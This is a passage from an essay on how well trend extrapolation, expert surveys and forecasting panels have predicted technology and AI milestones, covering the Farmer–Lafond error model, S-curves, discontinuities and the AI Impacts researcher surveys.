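Some critics reject the test because fooling people with an accepted style is not what they meant by art. In *School of Rembrandt, fake Vermeers, and AI art*, Sumner points out that Rembrandt's pupils and the forger Han van Meegeren also fooled experts. Van Meegeren's fake Vermeers now look so unlike the real ones that Sumner, who calls himself a mediocre critic, can easily tell them apart. AI pictures that passed the test in 2024 might be just as easy to spot in 2050. In *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, Lantz reports the blunter objection that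 the pictures are kitsch and most people like kitsch.

Frey told Fortune (2023) that generative AI is suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs". In their reappraisal, he and Osborne gave the example of *Fountain*, a urinal that Marcel Duchamp submitted to an exhibition as a work of art. They argued that no combination of Impressionist paintings would have led to it, and it's hard to see what prompt Duchamp could have typed to produce it. Unlike a video game, a work of an entirely new kind has no score for a program to optimise.

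This is a serious argument about originality, but it sets a much higher standard than the one behind the 4.2%. That figure covered painters, sculptors and illustrators, hardly any of whom invent a new kind of art, so Duchamp's standard would exclude most human artists as well as programs.

The choice between these standards can move the milestone by half a century:

| What counts | Date |
|---|---|
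| Galleries show drawings made by a program | 1970s or soon after |
| The public can get detailed pictures on request | 2022 |
| An AI picture wins a prize against human entries | August 2022 |
| Readers often take selected AI pictures for human work | 2024 |
| A program follows three of five difficult prompts | September 2022, December 2024 or June 2025 |
| Professional artists can only guess which pictures are AI | Not reached in 2024 |
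| A program follows any description that a human artist could | Not reached by mid-2025 |
| A program starts a new kind of art that critics value | No agreed date |

The first row refers to AARON, a program that began making line drawings in the 1970s and later appeared in galleries around the world. The painter Harold Cohen created AARON and wrote the rules it followed, so many people would credit him instead. If AARON counts, art reached its landmark first of the four fields, about twenty years before Deep Blue.

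The date in the last row might only become clear long afterwards. The organisers of the 1917 exhibition refused to show *Fountain*. Art professionals surveyed in 2004 named it the most influential artwork of the twentieth century.

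## How well trend extrapolation has forecast other technologies

Five bet results are too few to show whether a straight line through them can be trusted, but other technologies have longer records. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured the errors of trend forecasts using the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, polystyrene, beer and milk. They took the data up to many different past dates, forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

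Their rule generalises Moore's law, the prediction by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Under the rule, the cost of a technology falls by roughly the same percentage each year, but that percentage varies a great deal between technologies. Transistor costs halved in under a year and a half, whereas the cost of aluminium fell by about 2% a year.

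### Why the errors grow

Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. Farmer and Lafond assumed that y follows a random walk with drift:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

Here μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage pushes the cost above trend this year, next year's change starts from the higher level. Fitting a straight line by the usual method means assuming instead that each year's deviation disappears by the next.

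To forecast τ years ahead from the last m yearly changes, the forecaster adds τ times the average of those changes to the current level. As with the average gap between milestones, only the first and last observations affect that average.

The forecast can go wrong in two ways. First, there will be τ new shocks, each with variance K². If they are independent, their variances add up to τK². Second, the forecaster has only an estimate of μ. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two parts add:

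variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With m = 5, the bracket is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for one ten years ahead. The variance is 25 times larger at ten years, so the typical error is five times larger. Two-thirds of the ten-year variance comes from uncertainty about the slope. A longer record reduces that part but not the rest. Even with unlimited data, the typical error would be about 3.2 times larger at ten years than at one.

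The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few changes. With five changes, this doubles the expected squared error when errors are measured in units of the estimated K. These scaled errors follow a Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the bell curve, so a 95% range extends 2.8 units either way instead of 2.0.

With this formula, many short records can be tested together. Dividing each error by the estimated K and by the square root of τ + τ²/m should give errors that all follow the same distribution, so an error for milk two years ahead can be compared with one for transistors fifteen years ahead. Few of the 53 records were long enough to test the model on their own, but together they gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on six years of data.

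### When a good year follows a good year

The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as they should have been. Farmer and Lafond explained the excess by dropping the assumption that shocks are independent. In the revised model, a fraction θ of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change:

y(next year) − y(this year) = μ + v(next year) + θ × v(this year)

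where v is the new shock. If θ is positive, an unusually good year tends to precede another good one. The shocks then cancel out less often, and the forecasts stray further. One cause is mundane. Many of the yearly figures are averages over the year, and averaging a random walk produces this kind of correlation by itself.

With θ set to 0.63, the errors at horizons from one to twenty years collapsed onto one distribution, with deviations no larger than chance would produce. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, so some of the agreement was guaranteed. The average θ from the individual records was only about 0.25, and a model with that value failed the same test. I still think the result is fairly strong, because a single adjustable number could easily have failed to fit twenty horizons at once.

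Beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, although there was much less data to test forecasts that far ahead. Errors shrank as the record grew from 4 to 16 past changes, so old data were still useful for estimating the slope.

The choice of technologies probably makes the method look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They judged this from the complete records. A forecaster halfway through those records would not have known which technologies to drop, and would have made forecasts for some of those 13.

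### From an error in cost to an error in date

A milestone forecast predicts when a trend will cross a threshold. For five of the technologies, the table converts the error in level into an error in date by dividing it by the yearly change, as with the chess ratings. It uses the correlated version of the model and each technology's whole record. The errors are one standard deviation for a forecast ten years ahead, and they are rough because the published values of μ and K have only two decimal places.

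| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | Yearly noise, K | Typical error in cost | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | A factor of 3.2 | 2 years |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | A factor of 2.1 | 7 years |
| Magnesium | 0.04 | 0.09 | A factor of 1.5 | 11 years |
| Aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | A factor of 1.5 | 19 years |
| Milk | 0.02 | 0.02 | A factor of 1.1 | 5 years |

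The order nearly reverses between the last two columns. A forecaster can predict the cost of aluminium much better than that of transistors, but would be far worse at predicting when aluminium will reach a particular price than when transistors will. When a trend is slow, a small error in the predicted cost shifts the predicted date by many years. Aluminium's slope is also uncertain, at 0.02 give or take 0.013. At the lower end of that range, aluminium would take almost three times as long to reach a given price as it would at 0.02.

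A slow trend can still give a decent date if it has little noise, as milk's did. But slower trends usually have more noise relative to their slope. Across the 53 technologies, the noise, K, averaged about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall. Dividing K by the yearly fall gives noise equal to 0.8 years of improvement for a technology improving as fast as transistors, and almost 1.8 years for one improving by 2% a year.

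The same method gives the 1993 chess projection a much wider range of dates. Elo ratings are already logarithmic, so they need no conversion. The ten year-end ratings from 1984 to 1993 give nine yearly changes, which average 67 points with a standard deviation of 63. The simple random walk reaches Kasparov's level of 2,800 in the spring of 2002, a few months earlier than the straight line did. But its 90% range for the rating includes 2,800 from early 1998 until about the end of 2019, a span of almost 22 years, compared with about four years for the straight line.

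Both ranges contain 2003, when a program on the Swedish list first passed 2,800. The wide range is probably too wide for chess, because the early ratings tended to return toward the trend after an unusual year, which suggests that some of the noise was temporary measurement error. The narrow range assumes that all of it was. Ten ratings are too few to show how much of the noise was permanent, so the right range spans somewhere between 4 and 22 years.

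### Forecasting from production, and from experts

Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting Technological Progress*, reviews a decade of later work on these models. Much of that literature concerns Wright's law, which relates cost to experience instead of time:

cost = a × X^(−b)

where X is the total number of units produced so far, and a and b are constants. If b is 0.32, each doubling of X cuts the cost by a fifth. If X also grows by 40% a year, the cost falls by about 10% a year, exactly as a generalised Moore's law would have it.

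The two laws are hard to tell apart in practice. According to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026), they give similar forecasts because production has tended to grow exponentially while costs fell exponentially. The paper describes them as the best statistical methods found so far for forecasting average global costs. It also cites a study of the Second World War, when governments suddenly raised demand. The study found that higher production did lower costs, but that a plain time trend predicted costs about as well.

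A practical drawback of Wright's law is that the forecaster must first predict production, but this at least makes the assumption explicit. Extrapolating a time trend relies on the unstated assumption that people will keep increasing their efforts at the usual pace, which DeepMind did not do in Go.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested such models against experts on energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared forecasts for six technologies, made from various past years, with actual costs in 2019. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the study covered one method of questioning experts and four models, including two kinds that based forecasts on time or installed capacity.

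The models' ranges contained the actual cost more often, and their middle estimates were closer to it. But every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues thought that new policies and market forces had probably changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six technologies are closer to one test than to six, because the same policies affected them all. This sector-wide change may also be why these forecasts were too pessimistic while Farmer and Lafond's were slightly too optimistic over long periods.

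Meng and colleagues collected forecasts of ten technologies for 2030, and the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. There is little reason to think this confidence was justified, since *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that actual values too often fall outside experts' ranges. For example, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind power costs fell far more in five years than experts had predicted in 2015. By 2020, experts expected costs in 2050 to be half what they had forecast five years earlier.

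Experts have also erred in the other direction. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three, according to a history that Farmer and Lafond cite. Formal models don't necessarily do better. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most models of the energy economy overestimated the cost of renewable power and underestimated how quickly people would adopt it. The simple trend models differ in that researchers have checked them against decades of past data.

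### Scoring forecasts of events

Cost forecasts are easy to score because the outcome is a number. Forecasts of events are more like forecasts of AI milestones, but they are much harder to score.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) looked at nine features of technology forecasts and found that only two, the method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts from quantitative methods were the most accurate, but experts did best on how many of the events they predicted had happened by the time of the study. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are better for predicting when.

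Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a success if its error was no more than 30% of the horizon, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event came between 2007 and 2013. By this rule, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more. The analysis excluded horizons beyond 20 years as outliers. Predicted dates were as likely to be too early as too late.

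The drop is larger than it seems, because the rule allows larger errors in longer forecasts. A 20-year forecast can miss by six years and still pass. In the Farmer–Lafond model, errors grow more slowly than the horizon, so when the allowed error grows with the horizon, a larger share of long forecasts should pass. A smaller share did, perhaps because distant forecasts tend to concern things that nobody yet knows how to build, which have no trend to extrapolate.

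Hiroshi Yamashita's four-year forecast for Go would just pass this test, and Rémi Coulom's ten-year forecast would fail it by about five years.

A study of military forecasts reached a much more favorable result. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 statements about warfare in about 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements they felt qualified to judge from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), with partial credit allowed. The average score was 0.76. By another count, 81% of the statements were at least half true.

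Most of the difference from Fye and colleagues probably comes from the scoring. A statement counted as true if, by 2020, any advanced country had a working system that had passed its tests, or if someone was selling it or using it experimentally. A weapon that appeared in 2001 therefore scored as well as one that appeared in 2019. This is a reasonable way to judge a list of future weapons, but it barely tests whether the forecasts got the timing right. Under the same rule, a 1990 forecast that a computer would be chess champion by 2020 would have scored full marks, even though its date was 23 years too late.

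Kott and Perconti also left out statements that were too vague to score and removed caveats from others, so "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available". Hedging therefore made no difference to a forecast's score, whether or not the technology appeared. The scientists then had to guess which features the forecaster had in mind.

The list contains near-contradictions. One statement is that an electromagnetic gun will operate on an aircraft, and another is that no such guns will be available on land or air platforms, so one of the two was almost certain to be wrong. This helps explain why weapons for directly visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50, compared with 0.95 for sensors and 0.94 for electronic warfare. It may not explain the whole gap between the 43 physical technologies, which averaged 0.65, and the 38 information technologies, which averaged 0.87.

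*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) found a similar division in an older list. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communications succeeded, according to Kott and Perconti's summary. Albright attributed this to computers already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers did better, but so did those about robots and autonomous machines, so a simple division between information and physical technology doesn't fit all the results.

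These scores mean little without a comparison. For one study of mental health care, forecasters in 1981 predicted whether each of 18 developments would happen within 30 years, and they were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty. The military list has no such baseline, because nobody knows how many of its 81 statements an ordinary officer in 1995 would have thought obvious. Kott and Perconti also didn't count the technologies that appeared but that no one on their list had predicted, an omission they considered serious.

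Open Philanthropy searched for systematic studies of long-range forecasts and found only a few, all with many of the same weaknesses. The forecasts were often too imprecise to judge, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Luu had the same problem when he assessed individual futurists in *futurist predictions*. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%, but could not score John Naisbitt, whose predictions were too vague, though Naisbitt had probably been broadly right more often than most. Comparisons between forecasters may therefore favour vague ones, who can avoid a bad score without being more accurate.

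### S-curves and their ceilings

A falling cost can follow an exponential for decades because it never has to reach zero. Adoption is different, since no more than 100% of households can own a telephone. Growth of this kind usually follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The commonest formula is the logistic curve:

y = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the date at which y reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − y/L), so it falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached.

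Long before t₀, the curve is almost exponential, and the ceiling hardly affects it. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 with a growth rate of 0.5 a year.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 60 | 129 | 148 |
| 20 | 100 | 957 | 22,026 |

The first two curves differ by about 6% in year 4, which ordinary noise would hide, but almost tenfold by year 20. A forecaster in year 4 could fit either curve to the data equally well, and a better method of fitting would not help, because the data don't yet contain enough information to tell the curves apart.

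The first slowing of growth gives some indication of where the ceiling is, but it is easy to misread. Suppose growth has dropped from 50% to 45% a year. The formula then puts the ceiling at ten times the current level. If the true current rate could be anywhere from 42.5% to 47.5%, the ceiling could be anywhere from about 7 to 20 times the current level. If the slowdown was just a bad year, growth may not be approaching a ceiling at all. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* also notes that adoption is harder to project when a technology is new and its record is short.

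It helps to know a trend's ceiling from evidence other than the trend itself. Farmer and Lafond extended the growth trend in solar energy and found it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They gave no error range and warned that production seemed likely to depart from exponential growth. Solar energy has an obvious ceiling, because another two and a third doublings from 20% would bring it to 100%. The ceiling in chess was less certain, but Felten could estimate it from how often programs made mistakes, without waiting for ratings to level off.

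Theodore Modis forecast that great milestones would become rarer, but he had to infer the slowdown from the last few milestones on his list. An S-curve gives good reason to expect that growth will end at some point, but it is a poor tool for predicting when.

### Jumps

Progress can also jump ahead of the trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes AI Impacts' search for discontinuities in 37 technological trends. Ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once, measured at the earlier rate, and another five clearly produced between ten and a hundred years' worth. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists 53 events in all that were smaller or less certain than the top ten.

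Dividing ten by 37 does not give the share of technologies that make a century-sized jump, because a single trend can have several and because AI Impacts was looking for jumps. It found at least seven jumps of more than ten years in the speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic, two of them worth over a century, but none in American deaths from syphilis, even when penicillin arrived. Discover reported that the project offered people between $50 and $500 for strong examples. AI Impacts says it did not pick trends arbitrarily and was not trying to measure how often jumps occur in general.

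AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress, so the same improvement counts as a larger jump on a slow trend, for the same reason that slow trends give poor date forecasts. Nuclear weapons were worth about 6,000 years of earlier progress, which reflects how slowly explosives had been improving as well as how powerful the new bombs were. On a slow trend, noise alone can look like a jump. For aluminium, ten years of progress is a cost reduction of about 20%, and in the simple Farmer–Lafond model, random shocks would cut the cost by that much in a single year about once every 160 years. For solar modules, the same model makes a ten-year jump practically impossible.

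Farmer and Lafond found little sign of such extreme shocks in their data. Their results don't really conflict with AI Impacts' findings, because Farmer and Lafond used whatever cost records were available, while AI Impacts looked for surprises in many kinds of performance. Such shocks are probably much rarer in a randomly chosen trend than AI Impacts' list suggests. By most estimates, even AlphaGo's lead over earlier Go programs was less than ten years.

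### What carries over to AI

Farmer and Lafond's formula is most useful for an AI score that people measure every year in a stable unit, such as a chess rating. The general shape of the errors should carry over to AI, because any estimated slope becomes less reliable the further one projects it. The value of θ may not carry over, because it comes from data on chemicals, metals, electronics and energy, and none of these studies tested it on AI scores.

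The formula and the evidence behind it do not apply to a list of famous events. A forecaster who extrapolates from the gap between Deep Blue and AlphaGo has no yearly changes from which to estimate K, and the low error rates for cost forecasts do not support the resulting date. The studies of predicted events are the closest comparison, including the 14% success rate for predictions eleven years or more ahead. AI researchers make the same kind of prediction in surveys. The better results for computers are somewhat encouraging, but Albright attributed them to the steady trend in computing, which helps only with milestones that depend mainly on cheaper computers.

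For those milestones, the threshold is usually a bigger source of error than the trend. Transistor costs have historically fallen tenfold about every 4.6 years, and the typical error for a date ten years ahead is only about two years. But a threshold as uncertain as the brain's computing power could be wrong by a factor of 10,000, which could make the date wrong by more than 18 years even if transistor costs followed the trend perfectly.

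## How experts' dates for AI milestones turned out

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers to predict when AI will reach the same milestones. This makes their forecasts easier to check than the vague statements that most studies of old technology forecasts had to score. In 2016 she emailed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two prestigious machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them replied. Her survey asked when AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems.

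### Scoring the 2016 dates

In Asterisk in June 2023, Scott Alexander compared the panel's median dates with what had happened. He counted six milestones that the panel had predicted too early and six too late, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". The panel got two dates exactly right, 2019 for poker good enough to win the World Series of Poker and 2023 for a high-school history essay. But his table shows seven milestones predicted too early, including those already overdue, or eight if half a year counts as a miss.

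Alexander admits that this kind of grading is hard and subjective. He mentions three judges but doesn't name them. All three agreed that the poker program Pluribus met its milestone when it beat a group of players that included a World Series champion. The milestone required only play good enough to win the World Series, not an actual tournament win.

The survey also asked when tasks would become feasible, whereas Alexander scored whether AI had actually done them. According to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The panel expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020. It had not done so by 2023, but no large laboratory had much reason to try. Some dates that Alexander scored as too early may therefore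 have been about right, and the dates that were too late may have been even further off than they look.

The 2016 panel's dates do less well under Fye and colleagues' rule for technology forecasts, which allows an error of up to 30% of the horizon. By mid-2023 AI had reached eleven milestones, and four others were so overdue that their dates could no longer pass. Five of those fifteen dates pass, or 33%, close to the 38–39% that Fye and colleagues found for forecasts up to ten years ahead. On this evidence, the panel did about as well as technology forecasters usually do. The count is provisional, because nine of the outstanding milestones were due in 2026 and their dates would pass if AI reached them at any time from 2023 to 2029.

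### The 2022 panel

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording. About 740 researchers answered, 45 of whom had also taken part in 2016. When Alexander scored their dates, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the researchers had predicted. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

The nine out of nine tells us very little. The earliest date the panel gave for anything was 2024, and Alexander was scoring in 2023, so no milestone could yet be late. (He also left out two that he had counted as achieved when he scored the 2016 panel, transcribing speech and building a 3D scene from a video. Including them would make it eleven out of eleven, for the same reason.)

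The eight surprises are much better evidence against the panel's forecasts, as is the fact that three of the nine milestones had happened before the survey. Pluribus won at poker in 2019, but the panel expected a program of that standard in 2027. By 2021, AI could sort unfamiliar objects into classes and write simple Python programs, but the panel expected both in 2025.

Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so thought the question meant something harder. This explanation can be tested against ChatGPT, which came out less than four months after the survey closed. The judges ruled that it met five more milestones, including answering factual questions better than an expert and explaining its moves in a computer game. The panel had expected these five to take between four and ten years. A stricter judge might have rejected one or two of them, since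 ChatGPT often made up facts at that time, but most of the panel's dates would have been far too late even if the milestones had taken another year or two.

The panel also couldn't tell which milestones would come first. Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual order at 0.1–0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relation. The panel's dates for the six milestones that AI reached within a year of the survey average 2028.1, barely earlier than the 2028.4 average for the 23 that were still outstanding.

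### Why the dates slid

Alexander suspects that people choose a wait that sounds reasonable and work out the date from that. He cites Platt's law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasts of advanced AI always put it about 30 years away. If respondents always gave the same wait, their dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, whereas if they had a fixed date in mind and learned nothing new, their dates would have stayed the same. The median shift was three years.

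This would explain how similar people could forecast well in 2016 and badly in 2022. Suppose a task sounds like it should take seven years, and AI does it in 2023. People who say "seven years" in 2016 are exactly right, but people who say it in 2022 are six years too late.

However, some of the slide was unavoidable, because six milestones that were due before 2022 had not happened when the second survey opened and respondents had to give them new dates. Respondents also seem to be influenced by round numbers at least as much as by any sense of how long a milestone should take. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median dates were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five years away. With about half the milestones given the same date, the surveys can hardly rank them well.

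### Late 2026

The largest errors have been in mathematics. The 2016 panel expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, by 2051, and to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals by 2066. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. OpenAI had also announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, though formal validation could take several years. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 had not expected AI to solve such a problem until about 2054.

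| Milestone | 2016 panel | 2022 panel | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Probably reached by October 2026 |
| Matching the top Putnam competitors | 2051 | 2027 | Probably reached, since AI now solves harder problems |
| A high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Reached in 2023 |
| A song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | Suno made complete songs by 2025, but there is no agreed test |
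| Folding laundry as well as the best people | Mid-2021 | 2027 | Not reached by mid-2023 |
| Beating the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not reached by mid-2023 |

The last two rows show that the 2016 forecasts for laundry and Angry Birds were at least two or three years too early as dates for actual achievements. The song is harder to score because a place in the Top 40 also depends on marketing and on who is singing, so a song could be good enough without reaching the chart.

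The 2016 panel expected AI to manage laundry and Angry Birds about 30 to 46 years before it could win the Putnam competition or prove theorems. The panel seems to have ranked tasks by how hard people find them, as Frey and Osborne's group did with taxi drivers and painters. The 2022 panel moved the Putnam date 24 years earlier and the theorem date 29 years earlier. Alexander treated these changes as outliers that distorted the average shift, but they now look like the panel's best revisions. The new date for theorems was probably still about ten years too late.

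### Two wordings of one question

Grace also asked about the date of human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Since jobs are made up of tasks, a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

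| Answers collected | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In all four surveys it was more than fifty years later. (Alexander gives the 2016 date for occupations as 2138, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first reported 2059 for tasks.)

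Each of these dates is the year in which the respondents' average probability curve reaches 50%. Each respondent supplies three points, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within twenty and 90% within fifty. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's points, then average the curves.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the two wordings give such different answers, but they point to some differences in the questions. Only the version about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to estimate when four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than people who have thought about tasks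 in general.

Forecasts also depend on the form of the question. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of AI doing every task 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. The 2016 panel was inconsistent in the same way about classifying images. People asked for the year with a 50% chance said 2020, but people asked for the chance by 2026 also said 50%.

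Researchers' forecasts for human-level AI shift by decades depending on how the question is worded, which suggests that they don't have a worked-out view of when it will arrive. The headline date is therefore better evidence of how their mood changes from one survey to the next than of when human-level AI will arrive.

### What changed in 2023 and 2024

Experts' forecasts changed much more after ChatGPT was released. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which they expected AI to be able to do every task moved one year earlier. By October 2023 it had moved another 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation had moved 48 years earlier.

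The dates for individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The panel already expected most of those tasks within about ten years, which left little room for a 13-year shift. That larger shift may also reflect respondents' greater confidence about abilities that were not on the list.

The fourth survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was published in September 2026, but its answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives its forecast for every task as 2042. Measured from the year of each survey, the predicted wait has fallen from 45 years to 38, then 24, then 18. That counts against the simplest form of Platt's law, since these researchers shortened their forecasts in response to what they saw.

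Who answers may also skew the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups had replied at similar rates. The fourth survey probably has the opposite problem, because it likely underrepresents the people who build the most advanced systems. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%, before removing people it had invited by mistake. As Portfolio explains, it found those addresses through published papers, and the leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences it used.

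### Forecasters outside the field

Building AI and forecasting it are different skills, so people with a record of good forecasts might do better. On Metaculus, a website that scores users' predictions, forecasts about AI have been useful, but less so than forecasts about other things. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's combined forecasts outscored Laplace's rule of succession by 1.25 across all questions and by 0.88 on the AI questions.

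Metaculus's date for general AI was also unstable. On one popular question, it fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, then rose by about 15 years, and fell sharply again around April 2022. Commenters attributed the second fall to Google's language model PaLM, which showed that making models larger still improved them. Alexander thinks the forecasters overreacted to GPT-3 and then undid most of the change for no good reason.

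The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the results of a tournament on threats to humanity's survival. The institute compared experts with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting contests. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both experts and superforecasters did far better than educated members of the public.

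However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This is a point in favour of trend extrapolation, but the choice of questions helped the algorithms. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A tournament with many sudden jumps would have favoured people who could anticipate them.

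Forecasts of AI test scores a year ahead have been fairly good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, they expected 62% and the result was 82%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, they expected 60%. Epoch AI called that forecast fairly close when it believed the best score was 66.3%, but later corrected the score to 72.6%.

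More recent forecasts look much worse in Benjamin Todd's review. In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Oddly, around the start of 2025, Epoch AI's forecasters had already predicted a higher score than Todd's for the end of that year. People who follow AI closely can evidently disagree a lot even about a single benchmark score.

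On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average. AI reached 53% a year before that date. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd says he erred partly because he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one.

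Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on output or employment by then. Todd finds that only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly, because what they expected in six months took six to eighteen. But eighteen months is three times as long as they predicted. All of these results also come from the same eighteen months of fast progress, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to several independent ones. A forecaster who now corrects for underestimating AI assumes that the next eighteen months will resemble the last eighteen.

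The panel's forecasts for 2026 already look low. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 a model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours and the public three. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to Todd, a model reached three hours that month, but METR did not add its result until May, by which time many people had presumably answered.

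The three groups disagreed far more about when a model would manage eight-hour tasks. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. But Todd had found that superforecasters expected the slowest progress of the three groups on earlier questions, so neither they nor the experts are consistently more cautious.

Some of the panel's questions are hard to score for a different reason. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel, originally gave a 23% probability that AI progress would be "rapid" by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. If every panelist were certain that 23% of the panel would say "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, even though they would all expect most of the panel to choose something else. The institute reworded the result after a critic known as titotal objected,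 according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

Miles Brundage, who questioned how far AlphaGo was ahead of its trend, scored his own forecasts for 2017. He used the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25. Brundage scored 0.22, which is only a little better than that. He did better where he had numbers to extrapolate.

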